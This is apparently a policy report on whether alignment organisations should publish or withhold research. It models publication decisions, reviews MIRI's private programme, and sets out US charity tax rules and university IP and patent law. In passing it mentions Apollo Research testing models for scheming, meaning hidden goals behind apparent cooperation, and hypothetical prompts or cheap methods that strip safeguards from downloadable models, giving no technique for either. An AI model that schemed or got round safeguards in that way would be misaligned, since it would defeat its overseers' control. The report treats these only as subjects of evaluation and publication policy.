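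EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* gives two main arguments for openness. The first is that safety researchers without much money need access to the models themselves, especially to study how they work inside. The second is that withholding a model does little good once others know how to build it. EleutherAI thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. The 99% is EleutherAI's judgement, but it could point to several companies that had since built comparable models, and to OpenAI's estimate that its lead over imitators was about six months at best.

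EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do. Leahy has said that the group delayed or withheld several discoveries as information hazards, though an open community of volunteers found it hard to keep them from spreading. Today EleutherAI trains models and releases them along with datasets, evaluations and tools. It also studies safeguards that remain useful when anyone can download and retrain a model, a problem that its own releases make more pressing.

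Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to make the case. Apollo calls this "differential publishing". It shares each project as widely as the balance of benefit and risk allows, and removes sensitive details before publishing. Apollo continues to publish, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo evaluators worked with OpenAI and issued public reports.

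Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving the charity that had housed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It bought the intellectual property it wanted from the charity at a price based on an outside valuation. Of the four organisations, only MIRI and EleutherAI are still alignment nonprofits, and neither now appears to run a large secret research programme.

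### When is it worth withholding a result?

EleutherAI's argument about GPT-3 depends on how likely others are to publish the same thing. To model this, let B be the benefit of publishing a result, H the harm, and r the probability that others will soon publish it anyway.

If the team publishes, the world gets B − H. If the team withholds the result, someone else publishes it with probability r, and the world still gets B − H. Publishing now therefore adds (1 − r)(B − H).

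A result that does more harm than good is still harmful to publish, even if other people are close to finding it. The likelihood of rediscovery, r, reduces the net harm of publishing but cannot turn it into a benefit, because 1 − r cannot be negative. Withholding also has drawbacks, such as lost feedback and slower recruitment. If these add up to c, withholding is worthwhile only when (1 − r)(H − B) is greater than c, where H is the harm the result does and B is the good.

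Suppose a team finds a training method that makes models more obedient but also much more capable. In arbitrary units, let B be 40, H be 100 and c be 10. If r is 0.5, withholding the method avoids a net harm of 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is well above c, so the team should withhold it. If r is 0.9, withholding avoids a net harm of only 6, which is less than c, so the team should publish, even though the method does more harm than good. The two choices are equal when r is about 0.83.

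The model leaves out the value of delay. If others publish the method two years later, people may have used those years to prepare. Suppose that preparation improves the outcome by 20 units, after allowing for the benefits arriving late. With r at 0.9, withholding then gains another 0.9 × 20 = 18 units, for a total of 24 against a loss of 10, so the team should withhold after all. A high chance of rediscovery is therefore a weak reason to publish if defenders can make good use of the time.

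The model also assumes that people who rediscover a result will publish it. A company might instead quietly use a rediscovered training method, which would cause most of the harm while safety researchers elsewhere learned nothing. Withholding would then achieve less than the formula implies. A team can also share a result with a few people instead of publishing it or withholding it entirely.

Nobody can measure B or H precisely. Their main use here is to show where two collaborators disagree. A professor and a nonprofit may agree that a method is dangerous but disagree about r, and they could narrow that disagreement by asking who else is working on the problem.

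### When several people can each decide

Collaborators can also go wrong when any of them can act alone. The most optimistic member then decides for everyone, so the group acts too often even if all its members mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

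Suppose five collaborators have a result they ought to withhold, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If any one of them can publish it alone, the result stays private only if all five judge correctly. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance of a wrongful release.

If each of the five collaborators holds a veto, a wrongful release requires all five to make the same mistake, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. But a single mistaken veto can also block a result that ought to be published. If each collaborator has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a result dangerous, the chance that it is withheld is 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognised this reverse problem, in which any one person can spoil a worthwhile plan.

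University rules generally protect each researcher's right to publish, which is closer to letting any collaborator release a result. Conjecture requires every project member to agree before release, so each of them has a veto. In a joint project, the two sides may therefore disagree about whether to publish a paper even when they agree about the facts, because university rules guard against wrongly withholding results, while Conjecture's guards against wrongly releasing them.

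A majority vote does much better on these numbers. At least three of the five would have to be wrong at once, so the chance of error in either direction is just under 1%. This assumes that people make mistakes independently. Collaborators who trained together and have read the same drafts will often make the same mistake, so a vote among them protects less than calculated.

Wrongly withholding a result is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one, because a team can publish later but can't take back a release. This is a good reason to lean towards vetoes for the most dangerous results, provided that somebody looks at the withheld work again.

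### The case for openness

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes that researchers miss. A small group that shares the same assumptions tends to overlook the same errors. Deconfusion research probably needs outside critics more than most work does, because experiments rarely contradict it. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations.

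Computers can now do some of this checking in private. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A team that withholds its results can use the same tools to confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions. But a proof checker can't verify that a definition of "aligned" captures what people want from an AI system, and that is where alignment theory seems most likely to go wrong.

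Openness also helps projects recruit. EleutherAI's volunteers could show their ability by contributing to public projects, whereas an organisation that works in private has fewer chances to try out newcomers. Doctoral students need publications to find their next job, so a secretive project may lose the best of them before it starts, which matters in a field as small as alignment.

Withholding findings also makes a nonprofit harder to trust, because outsiders can't tell whether it is guarding a dangerous discovery or has discovered nothing. Alignment nonprofits ask governments and donors to take unusual claims about AI seriously, which is easier when those people can examine the research. The nonprofits also need AI companies to adopt their methods, and a company is unlikely to change how it trains its models because of a result it can't inspect.

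These drawbacks apply to every result that an organisation withholds, while the benefits come only from withholding the dangerous ones. Suppose that one result in twenty is like the training method above, for which withholding avoids 30 units of net harm when r is 0.5. If withholding does 10 units of harm per result, withholding all twenty would do 200 units, even before counting the good that the nineteen harmless results could have done. On these numbers, a team should publish by default and withhold only the dangerous results.

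MIRI's side replies that nobody can pick out the exception in time, because the uses of an insight may not become clear for years. Much of the disagreement about secrecy is about whether researchers can recognise a dangerous result when they first see it. They often can when the result is a set of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards, but Soares's worry is much more reasonable when it is a new theory of how machines learn.

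### Has withholding worked?

MIRI's private research programme is the longest test of withholding. It sought new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's neural networks. In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and did not mention secrecy as a possible cause.

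Ambitious research often fails in public too, so it would be unfair to blame secrecy for the programme's failure. An employee's comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* allow a rough comparison. The employee considered MIRI's earlier, mostly public work on the theory of agents a clear success, but said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. That push came after the private programme began, so it may not be quite the same work. It was also more speculative than the earlier work, and outsiders can judge only the research they can see.

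There is also little sign that secrecy prevented harm. MIRI's programme did not achieve its aims, so it probably had little to offer a company trying to build AI quickly, although some of its ideas may have been useful for other purposes. Withholding hides failures too, so another group could spend years on the same approach without learning why MIRI gave it up.

The effect on funding was mixed. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone, and decided it did not need a formal fundraiser that winter. Large funders were evidently willing to support work they could not fully see, or had other ways to judge it. When MIRI next appealed to the public, in 2025, one commenter complained that donors could not assess an organisation that hid most of its work. A MIRI employee replied that it withheld full lists of its outputs more to keep its plans flexible than to contain dangerous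 information. If so, the policy had led outsiders to mistake an ordinary lack of reporting for secrecy about dangerous findings.

MIRI's experience is of little use for judging misuse risk. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) is the best guide to that risk. In it, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a good defence exists and how easily defenders can spread the defence. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of AI, where a defence may require changes in how people and institutions behave.

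Their framework is theoretical, but it separates cases that a single rule would treat alike. Suppose a team finds prompts that defeat the safeguards on a model hosted on a company's own servers. The company can change the model for all its users at once, so the team can warn the company and publish soon afterwards. If the team instead finds a cheap way to remove safeguards from models that people have already downloaded, nobody can fix the existing copies, so the case for withholding the method is much stronger.

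In 2026, AI made rediscovery more likely, at least in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them with little human effort on each. A team that privately solves a well-known problem can no longer count on having years before someone else solves it.

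Withheld results in alignment theory are somewhat protected from rediscovery, because many of the field's questions are not on anyone's list of open problems. Soares wrote in 2018 that naming a problem precisely is a large part of solving it. Other researchers are probably less likely to rediscover a new concept than the proof of a known conjecture, but the chance could rise sharply once somebody publishes the question. A team that wants to withhold an answer may therefore have to withhold the question too.

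Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026 at nearly the same time, which suggests that r was high among companies with the most advanced models, even if it was low for everyone else. There would be little point in withholding the methods if the only aim were to keep them secret permanently.

The stronger reason to withhold the methods is to give people who rely on the older algorithms time to switch. The companies said in their joint statement that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so people can switch to those. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Each month the methods stay secret should let more systems change over. The announcement came on 5 December, so it is too early to know whether the methods will stay secret long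 enough.

Withholding findings to avoid speeding up AI development helps only if alignment researchers make enough progress in the meantime, and MIRI's private programme did not. The evidence therefore better supports withholding a specific method while defenders act on it than keeping a whole field of theory private indefinitely.

### Must an American charity publish its research?

A US nonprofit also has to consider its tax status. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charitable, educational and scientific organisations, among others, from federal income tax, and donors can usually deduct their gifts. Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5) requires a scientific organisation to do research in the public interest.

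Research can meet this requirement if the organisation makes the results available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis, does the research for a federal, state or local government, or directs it towards benefiting the public. Examples of research that benefits the public include work published in a form available to interested readers and the search for a cure for a disease, for which the regulation does not mention publication. A charity therefore has no general duty to publish every result, and an alignment nonprofit could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is much like looking for a cure.

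Under a separate, stricter clause, an organisation does not qualify as scientific if it keeps ownership or control of "more than an insubstantial portion" of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not make them available to the public. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "insubstantial".

This clause could matter for code, because a nonprofit usually owns the copyright in its employees' programs. A large body of unreleased software might count against the organisation, and a secret training method could qualify as a process. An unpublished theorem fits the clause's list less clearly, though the copyright in a private write-up might count. Managed access may not solve the problem, since giving material only to vetted people is not obviously nondiscriminatory.

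A nonprofit that fails this test may still qualify as a charitable or educational organisation, and MIRI's books and public campaigns probably fit the educational category more easily than its private research did. MIRI still described itself as a 501(c)(3) organisation more than five years after it adopted its policy. It had evidently kept its tax exemption despite the policy, but the Internal Revenue Service may never have looked into the question.

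The tax authorities have been more explicit about research for commercial sponsors. Under Revenue Ruling 76-296, from 1976, such research is in the public interest if the charity publishes the results promptly, but not if it withholds them or delays them significantly beyond the time reasonably needed to establish ownership rights such as patents. In that case, the charity may owe tax on the income. An alignment nonprofit that tests a company's model for a fee and promises to keep the results confidential could owe this tax, even if both sides agreed to secrecy for safety reasons.

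## Who owns what a joint project produces?

Ownership determines whose permission a team needs to release a result, and whether another owner could release a result the team wants to withhold. Nobody owns a theorem, and papers usually belong to their authors, so a university's ownership claims matter mostly for code, datasets, model weights and inventions. The University of California (UC) is a good example because it publishes unusually detailed rules and its Berkeley campus hosts the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

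### Theorems, papers and notebooks

UC's ownership policy covers "discoveries" as well as inventions, but it cannot give UC ownership of a theorem, because the law doesn't let anyone own one. A practical method that uses a theorem, such as a new training method, might be patentable, however. American patent law requires something more than an abstract idea, and European patent law excludes mathematical methods only "as such".

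Academic authors own their papers largely because universities let them. American copyright law normally gives an employer the copyright in whatever its employees write as part of their jobs. Courts used to make an exception for teachers, but legal scholars disagree about whether it survived the Copyright Act of 1976, according to the University of California's *Copyright ownership policy FAQs*. UC avoids the dispute by transferring any copyright it may have in scholarly works to "academic authors", who are employees with a general obligation to produce such works. UC students also own their theses except in extraordinary circumstances, according to the university's *Copyright ownership* (2021).

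A sponsor's money usually has little effect on who owns a paper. If UC has promised a sponsor a report, UC owns the report unless the contract names another owner, but a journal article about the same findings will usually still belong to its authors.

Research notebooks are a small exception. A 1958 UC regulation makes "notebooks and other original records of the research" the university's property, although UC Santa Barbara says that UC's newer data policy doesn't cover informal notes. UC might therefore own the notebook in which a professor first wrote a proof, even though the professor owns the paper and nobody owns the theorem. Owning the notebook would give UC little control over the proof, because anyone who understood it could write it down again.

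Ownership rules seldom matter for theoretical alignment work. A professor and a nonprofit's theorist can usually publish a proof without asking a licensing office, and neither institution can use patent or copyright law to stop the other's researcher from publishing the idea. A nonprofit that wants to keep a theoretical insight private must get a promise of confidentiality before sharing it, and many universities will agree to confidentiality only within narrow limits. Ownership starts to matter when the theorists turn their work into software, for example by writing the proof as code that a computer can check.

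### Code, datasets and model weights

UC counts software as a scholarly work if an academic author writes it as part of their research, so the author may own the copyright. UC keeps the copyright if it promised the software to a sponsor, or if the author used "significant university resources", which means more support than colleagues in a similar position generally get. An ordinary salary, a laptop and the campus network don't count as significant. Free use of dedicated equipment that most colleagues can't use probably does, and that could easily include a laboratory's own cluster of AI chips.

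A staff engineer in the same laboratory usually has no general obligation to produce scholarly works, so UC owns that engineer's code.

UC also keeps any patent rights in a program when it transfers the copyright to a professor. So the professor could be free to post the code but unable to give anyone permission to use a patented method in it.

American copyright protects only what humans write, so the parts of a program that an AI system wrote with little human control may have no copyright owner. The team would then need no copyright permission to release those parts, but a patent or a promise of confidentiality could still restrict their release.

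Some universities require approval before researchers can release code under an open licence. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Blanket IP Waiver when Sponsor requires Open Access/Open Source* (2025) lets researchers use a standing waiver if an American nonprofit sponsor's written policy requires open release. They must apply for an individual waiver if they only prefer to release the code, or if the sponsor is a company or based abroad. An American alignment nonprofit could therefore spare its academic partners some paperwork by putting an open-source requirement in its written policy.

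Copyright often does not protect research data, because nobody can own bare facts. The University of California (UC) nevertheless claims ownership of the data its researchers generate, even if they store the data on their own devices. It also claims most data from doctoral students who work on a professor's project or use university resources for their research. *Frequently Asked Questions about UC's Research Data Policy* confirms that researchers may still publish their results and share findings.

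The University of California (UC) does not generally claim data that outsiders generate, unless a university researcher has modified the data as part of their role. If a nonprofit lends a UC laboratory 5,000 prompts that make models misbehave, and a doctoral student on the project sorts and relabels them, UC could claim the modified dataset. According to UC Santa Barbara, only an authorised official can sign away the university's rights in research data, so an email from the professor would not be enough.

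The law on model weights is much less clear. A training process computes them, so they may lack the human authorship that American copyright requires. UC's definition of intellectual property includes "developments, systems, methods, and materials", which seems broad enough to cover weights, and UC might also treat them as research data. But a university policy can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. In practice, control over weights depends mostly on who has a copy and what they have agreed to do with it.

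Many alignment teams start from a model that someone else trained. That model is background IP, meaning intellectual property that a party held before the project or developed outside it. The team needs to comply with any limits the original licence puts on redistribution, even if everyone on the project agrees to release the modified weights.

### How Stanford lost sole ownership of an invention

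Under American law, an invention generally belongs first to its inventor, even if the inventor is an employee. Employers therefore ask researchers to sign contracts that transfer their inventions, and the exact wording matters. A researcher who "agrees to assign" future inventions is only promising to do so, and keeps legal title to each one until they sign it over. The words "hereby assigns" make a present assignment, which transfers future inventions without a second signature.

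The difference between "agree to assign" and "do hereby assign" decided a dispute over a blood test for HIV. The U.S. Supreme Court described the dispute in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular Systems* (2011), usually called *Stanford v. Roche*. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow around 1988 and signed a form agreeing to assign inventions to the university. Holodniy's supervisor then arranged a research visit to Cetus, a small company that had developed a Nobel Prize-winning technique for copying DNA. To get access, Holodniy signed a visitor's form with the words "do hereby assign".

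Holodniy spent nine months at Cetus working with its employees to devise a method for measuring the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. He then returned to Stanford, where colleagues helped test the method. Stanford obtained written assignments from its researchers and secured three patents. Roche, which had bought Cetus's rights in 1991, sold HIV test kits that used the method, and Stanford sued it in 2005.

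The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, held that Cetus had acquired Holodniy's rights through the visitor's form. Holodniy had only promised to assign his rights to Stanford, so when he later signed the assignment, he had none left to transfer. Roche was therefore a co-owner of the patents, and Stanford could not sue it for infringing them.

Stanford also relied on the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which governs inventions made with federal research money. A university may "elect to retain title" to such an invention if it reports the invention to the funding agency, makes that choice in writing within two years and applies for a patent in time. The government receives a free licence to use the invention. The National Institutes of Health had funded some of the HIV work, so Stanford argued that the act had automatically given it ownership of the invention.

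The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It reasoned that nobody can "retain" something they do not already have, so the act applies only once the university has acquired the invention from the inventor. The Court noted that on Stanford's reading, a single dollar of federal funding might be enough to take an invention away from its inventor.

The Court did not review the Federal Circuit's interpretation of the two contracts, and three justices were open to reconsidering the rule behind it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Holds the Bayh-Dole Act Only Lets Employers Keep What They Already Have* (2011) that Stanford would have won under an older rule because Holodniy signed Stanford's agreement first. The older rule has some appeal, since few researchers would notice the difference between the two phrases. But the Federal Circuit has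 continued to apply its own rule. In *Omni MedSci v. Apple* (2021), it held that a University of Michigan bylaw under which certain patents "shall be the property of the University" was not a present assignment.

A university that wants to be sure of owning an invention needs a signed, correctly worded form, because a general statement of ownership in its policy may not be enough. Since 2018, the standard terms of federal research awards have also required universities to obtain written assignments from their research employees.

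### The form a visitor signs

After *Stanford v. Roche*, UC decided that the wording of its form put its rights at risk. In late 2011 it told all faculty, staff and visiting scholars to sign an amendment stating that the assignment takes place on signing. UC Santa Cruz's notice, *Amendment to Patent Acknowledgement or Agreement*, says the amendment was meant to protect UC from consulting and visitor arrangements that might inadvertently give its rights away.

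The Riverside campus's copy of the University of California (UC) patent form, *Patent Policy and Acknowledgment*, includes the words "I acknowledge my obligation to assign, and do hereby assign". The San Francisco campus's copy, *Patent Acknowledgement Form*, has the same wording. Both have a signature line for an "Employee/Guest" and cover inventions that the signer makes while using any university research facilities. The Riverside copy still has the 1997 patent policy attached, which UC replaced in 2024, so a visitor should check the wording of the version they receive.

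An alignment nonprofit can therefore end up in Stanford's position. Suppose an engineer's employment contract with the nonprofit uses the words "agree to assign" for inventions, and the engineer then spends a summer in a Berkeley laboratory and signs UC's form. If the engineer invents a training method there, UC will probably own the engineer's rights in it, even though the nonprofit paid the engineer's salary and had the earlier contract.

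If the nonprofit's contract instead has the words "hereby assign", the nonprofit will probably own the invention, because the engineer had no rights to future inventions left to give UC. But the engineer will have broken UC's rule against conflicting contracts, and UC may have promised a sponsor rights in the invention.

In the Riverside and San Francisco copies, the signer assigns only inventions and patents. American law requires a signed document to transfer a copyright, so the nonprofit probably keeps the copyright in code its engineer writes during the visit, unless the engineer or the nonprofit signs another document that transfers it. UC could still argue that it owns the copyright, because in its policy it claims software that anyone creates using its research facilities, and it might not give up that claim.

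UC campuses can offer visitors different terms. The UCLA Technology Development Group's *Implementing Procedures on Policy Exceptions Under the 2024 UC Policy on Inventions* (2024) include an agreement for visiting academics that is also open to research scientists from American nonprofit research institutions. The visitor assigns inventions jointly to their employer and the university, and an authorised representative of the employer also signs the agreement. The joint assignment also covers any works of authorship, such as code, that the two institutions would claim under their policies.

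The conditions attached to joint ownership make this agreement a poor fit for many alignment projects. The visitor needs UCLA's written permission to use its research funds or take part in its sponsored research, which probably rules out most well-funded laboratory projects. The visitor also promises not to use or disclose the employer's confidential information while at UCLA, so a nonprofit's engineer could not bring a private collection of dangerous prompts to the laboratory.

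UCLA has a separate agreement for visitors from abroad or from outside academia. It permits confidential material from the visitor's employer if a research agreement between the two institutions lists that material. The visit must last less than two years and have a written scope of work, and the head of the host department must accept the financial and legal risks. The employer and UCLA own any inventions equally. This agreement looks more suitable for a British nonprofit, or for an American one that needs to share hazardous data.

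A nonprofit that needs only computing power may be able to avoid the patent acknowledgment form. The University of California's *Exemptions to Signing the Patent/IP Acknowledgment* (2025) recommends exempting people who use an approved fee-charging facility on behalf of an outsider that pays the external rate. Each campus decides which exemptions to adopt. If a campus's computing cluster is on the approved list, paying the external rate could prevent a dispute over who owns the resulting software.

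### What each co-owner can do alone

When two institutions own the same patent or program, each country's law determines what either can do without the other's consent, unless the owners have agreed otherwise. For patents, these default rules are in Title 35 of the U.S. Code and the UK's Patents Act 1977.

| What a co-owner wants to do | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Use a jointly owned patent | May do so alone, and keeps any profit | May do so alone, and keeps any profit |
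| License a jointly owned patent to others | May grant a non-exclusive licence alone | Needs the other owners' consent |
| Release jointly owned code under an open licence | May do so alone, but must share any profit from licensing | Needs the other owners' consent |

An open licence is non-exclusive, because many people can receive the same permission. US copyright law lets a co-owner grant such a licence alone, so a professor who co-owns a program with a nonprofit can release it even if the nonprofit thinks it will speed up AI development. In the UK, copyright law lets each co-owner veto the release of the code, but the veto does not cover the ideas in the program.

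These defaults apply only to code that people own jointly. American law treats a program as a joint work if its authors intended to merge their contributions into a single whole. British law requires that the contributions not be distinct. If an engineer writes one file and a professor writes another, a British court may decide that each owns a separate work. The team would then need permission from both to release the whole program.

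Code on a public website soon reaches users in many countries, and a licence that one American co-owner grants alone may not be valid everywhere. The safest course is to get every co-owner's written agreement before release, even if American law does not require it.

British universities also differ in what they claim from students. A student is not normally an employee, so to own the student's work the university needs a contract or a rule that the student has accepted. In *Oxford University Innovation v Oxford Nanoimaging* (2022), the High Court upheld Oxford's claim to a doctoral student's work on a microscope and rejected the argument that the university's terms were unfair.

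### Why a patent can't hide a hazard

A patent is a bad way for a nonprofit to control a dangerous invention it co-owns if the danger lies in people knowing how the invention works, because the applicant has to disclose that. Patent offices in the US, the UK and Europe normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. If a team first applied in March 2027 for a patent on a cheap way to strip a model's safeguards, anyone could read the instructions from September 2028.

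Patent applicants can avoid early publication in a few ways. An American applicant that will not seek patents in countries that publish applications can ask for its application to stay private, but the patent office still publishes any patent it grants. An applicant can also withdraw the application before it is published and keep the invention secret, but then gets no patent. Governments can order secrecy for national security, but a team can't count on such an order and might not want one.

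After publication, the patent holder could sue people who use the method. That might deter a large company in a country where the patent applies. It would do little against criminals, or against developers in countries where nobody has patented the method.

The University of California's (UC's) licensing rules make a patent even less useful for containing a hazard. Whenever UC licenses its intellectual property, it must reserve the right for itself and other nonprofits to use it. An alignment nonprofit therefore could not use an exclusive licence to keep every other laboratory from using a dangerous UC invention.

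Federal funding can also prevent a university from quietly abandoning a patentable invention. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the university must report the invention to the funding agency. The University of California says it must return the patent rights to the government if it decides not to patent or otherwise commercialise a federally funded invention. The government could then apply for a patent itself, and the application would normally become public. A team worried about such disclosure should talk to the agency before the university decides.

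Publishing a paper before applying for a patent can make the invention unpatentable. In Europe, including the UK, an invention must be new when the applicant files, and the inventor's own preprint, talk or public code can mean that it no longer is. The exceptions are narrow and mostly cover breaches of confidence and certain official exhibitions. In the US, inventors generally have a year after their own disclosure to apply. If a team posts its paper on 1 March 2027, it usually loses its European rights that day but can still apply in the US until 1 March 2028.

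Publishing a method before filing for a patent can forfeit European rights, which is one reason universities ask researchers to report inventions before publishing, and why many accept short publication delays for patent filings. A nonprofit that wants open release may see that loss as an advantage, since a public description also makes it harder for anyone else to patent the method later. The US one-year grace period is a problem for the nonprofit, because a university could let its professor publish the code and then apply for a patent on the method. The nonprofit should therefore ask for a decision on patents before release.

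### A professor, a student and an engineer write a tool

Suppose a Berkeley professor, a doctoral student and a nonprofit's engineer write a tool for training models to admit when they are uncertain. The professor writes the training procedure, the student writes the tests, and the engineer writes the code that runs the tool across many chips. The professor and the engineer also together devise a new training method that might be patentable. The engineer works in the nonprofit's office and on its machines, and has signed a contract containing the words "hereby assign".

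At first nobody has an outside grant, the student is not an employee, and the two Berkeley researchers write their code with ordinary university resources. The table compares this with a project in which UC has promised the tool to a sponsor under a grant agreement that does not name another owner.

| Contributor | Who owns their code without a grant | Who owns it if UC promised the tool to a sponsor | Who owns their rights in an invention |
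|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | The professor | UC | UC |
| Doctoral student | The student | UC | UC, if the student used research facilities or university research funds; otherwise the student |
| Nonprofit's engineer | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, unless it agreed otherwise | The nonprofit |

Small changes to the facts can change who owns a contribution. If UC employs the student as a research assistant mainly to write the tests, UC probably owns them, unless the job includes a general obligation to produce scholarly work. If the professor needs free use of a dedicated cluster to create the training code, UC may keep that copyright too. If the engineer moves into the laboratory and signs UC's form, the contract with the nonprofit should still take priority for inventions, but UC would have grounds to complain.

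The engineer's contract matters more for the invention than for the code. Without written terms, the nonprofit would normally own the code its employee wrote for work, but the engineer would normally own their share of the invention.

Writing code does not by itself make someone an inventor. Under American patent law, an inventor must have helped conceive the idea, and the University of California warns students that someone who only carried out another person's instructions does not qualify. If the professor had thought of the whole method and the engineer had only programmed it, UC alone would own the invention.

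To release the tool under an open licence, the team could proceed as follows:

1. List who wrote each part, who employed them and which machines and grants they used. The project's version history will answer much of this.
2. Check every grant, visitor form and employment contract for ownership terms. A contract with a sponsor usually overrides UC's general copyright policy.
3. Report the training method to UC's licensing office and ask whether it plans to apply for a patent.
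4. Get written permission from each copyright owner. Without a grant, these are the professor, the student and the nonprofit. With the grant described above, they are UC and the nonprofit.
5. Get permission from UC and the nonprofit to use any patent rights in the method, and choose a licence that grants those rights clearly. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence includes a patent licence from each contributor, but a professor can't grant rights that belong to UC.
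6. Check that the licence is compatible with any outside code in the tool.

If UC owns part of the code, it can give its copyright back to the people who wrote the code, but its policy requires them to agree not to develop it further with university resources. A laboratory that accepted this condition could not use its own funds to fix bugs in the tool. It would usually do better to ask UC to keep the copyright and release the code under an open licence.

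Suppose the nonprofit changes its mind because the training method also makes models much more capable. It can refuse to license the engineer's code, but if the whole tool is a joint work under American law, the professor may be able to release it anyway. The professor can also publish a paper on the method, which a competent programmer could use to replace the engineer's part.

### Two arrangements at Berkeley

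In the BAIR Open Research Commons, a program of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, companies and academics work together on student-led projects. Berkeley and all its commercial partners would share the outcomes and intellectual property of every project, according to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, which reproduces an announcement about one partner, Wave Computing.

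The announcement leaves open whether every partner would co-own each result or receive a licence to use it. Either way, a pool like this would spare the partners much of the work of tracing who wrote which part. It suits projects whose members all want wide access. It would be a poor choice for a nonprofit worried about acceleration risk, because the first to receive a new method would include companies well placed to use it.

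The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, has instead supplied staff to CHAI, a university laboratory. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI, partly so that it could hire contractors and part-time employees to help CHAI. A further $250,000 grant was for machine learning engineers dedicated to the collaboration, because Open Philanthropy believed CHAI could make progress faster with more engineering support.

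Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the two grants contain no terms on who would own the engineers' code or inventions, so what follows is an inference from the general rules. BERI would normally own the copyright in code that its employees wrote for the project. Independent contractors would usually own the copyright in their code, so BERI would need a written assignment from each contractor before it could release their work.

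UC's claim to the engineers' inventions would depend on whether they used CHAI's research facilities. If the engineers had worked entirely from BERI's office, UC would have had little basis for a claim, but they would have had less of the daily contact with CHAI's researchers that makes such help useful.

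## What do funders require on ownership and publication?

A grant agreement can override the default rules on who owns a project's results and who may publish them. Two British public funders of alignment research have published fairly detailed terms. The Alignment Project leaves ownership with the recipient but gives the government a licence to publish the results. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) required open release from some teams in its Safeguarded AI programme and planned tight security for another. Private funders' terms are harder to find.

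### What the Alignment Project's sample agreement allows

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, whose other funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published a sample agreement for the projects it funds directly. Recipients funded by others may get different terms. The sample is a working template, with several cross-references to a nonexistent "paragraph 0", so a signed agreement may differ from it.

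Clause 17.2 gives the recipient ownership of the material it produces. Clause 17.3 gives the government a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence to use this material "for the purpose of supporting other projects". "Use" includes publishing the material and selling products that contain it, and the government can sublicense these rights.

The agreement does not define "other projects", so the phrase gives a recipient little protection. The government could presumably publish a method so that other grantees can build on it, or sublicense it to a company that is testing safeguards. It would find it harder to justify a release that supported no project.

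The licence applies to "all material" that the recipient or its representatives produce during the funding period. Taken literally, this means that a university that accepted a six-month grant for one laboratory would license six months of work by every department. DSIT almost certainly did not intend this, since the agreement treats work unconnected with the funded activities as background IP. But the clause on background IP covers only its ownership, so a careful university would ask to limit the licence to the funded work.

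The "representatives" include the recipient's agents and consultants, so if a nonprofit's engineer consults for a university team, the licence may cover the engineer's contributions even though the nonprofit never signed the agreement. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) makes the host organisation responsible for contracts with its collaborators and for the risks of choosing them. A nonprofit should read the host's grant agreement before its staff contribute anything.

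### Can a recipient withhold a dangerous finding?

Suppose that in the fourth month of a six-month DSIT grant, a university team discovers a cheap way to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download, and wants to keep the method secret.

The sample agreement has no general requirement to publish research, so the team can decide not to write a paper. But the team has to send the government monthly performance reports, and AISI also expects a final report on the key findings. The government can ask for any further information it reasonably needs to check how the team has used the grant.

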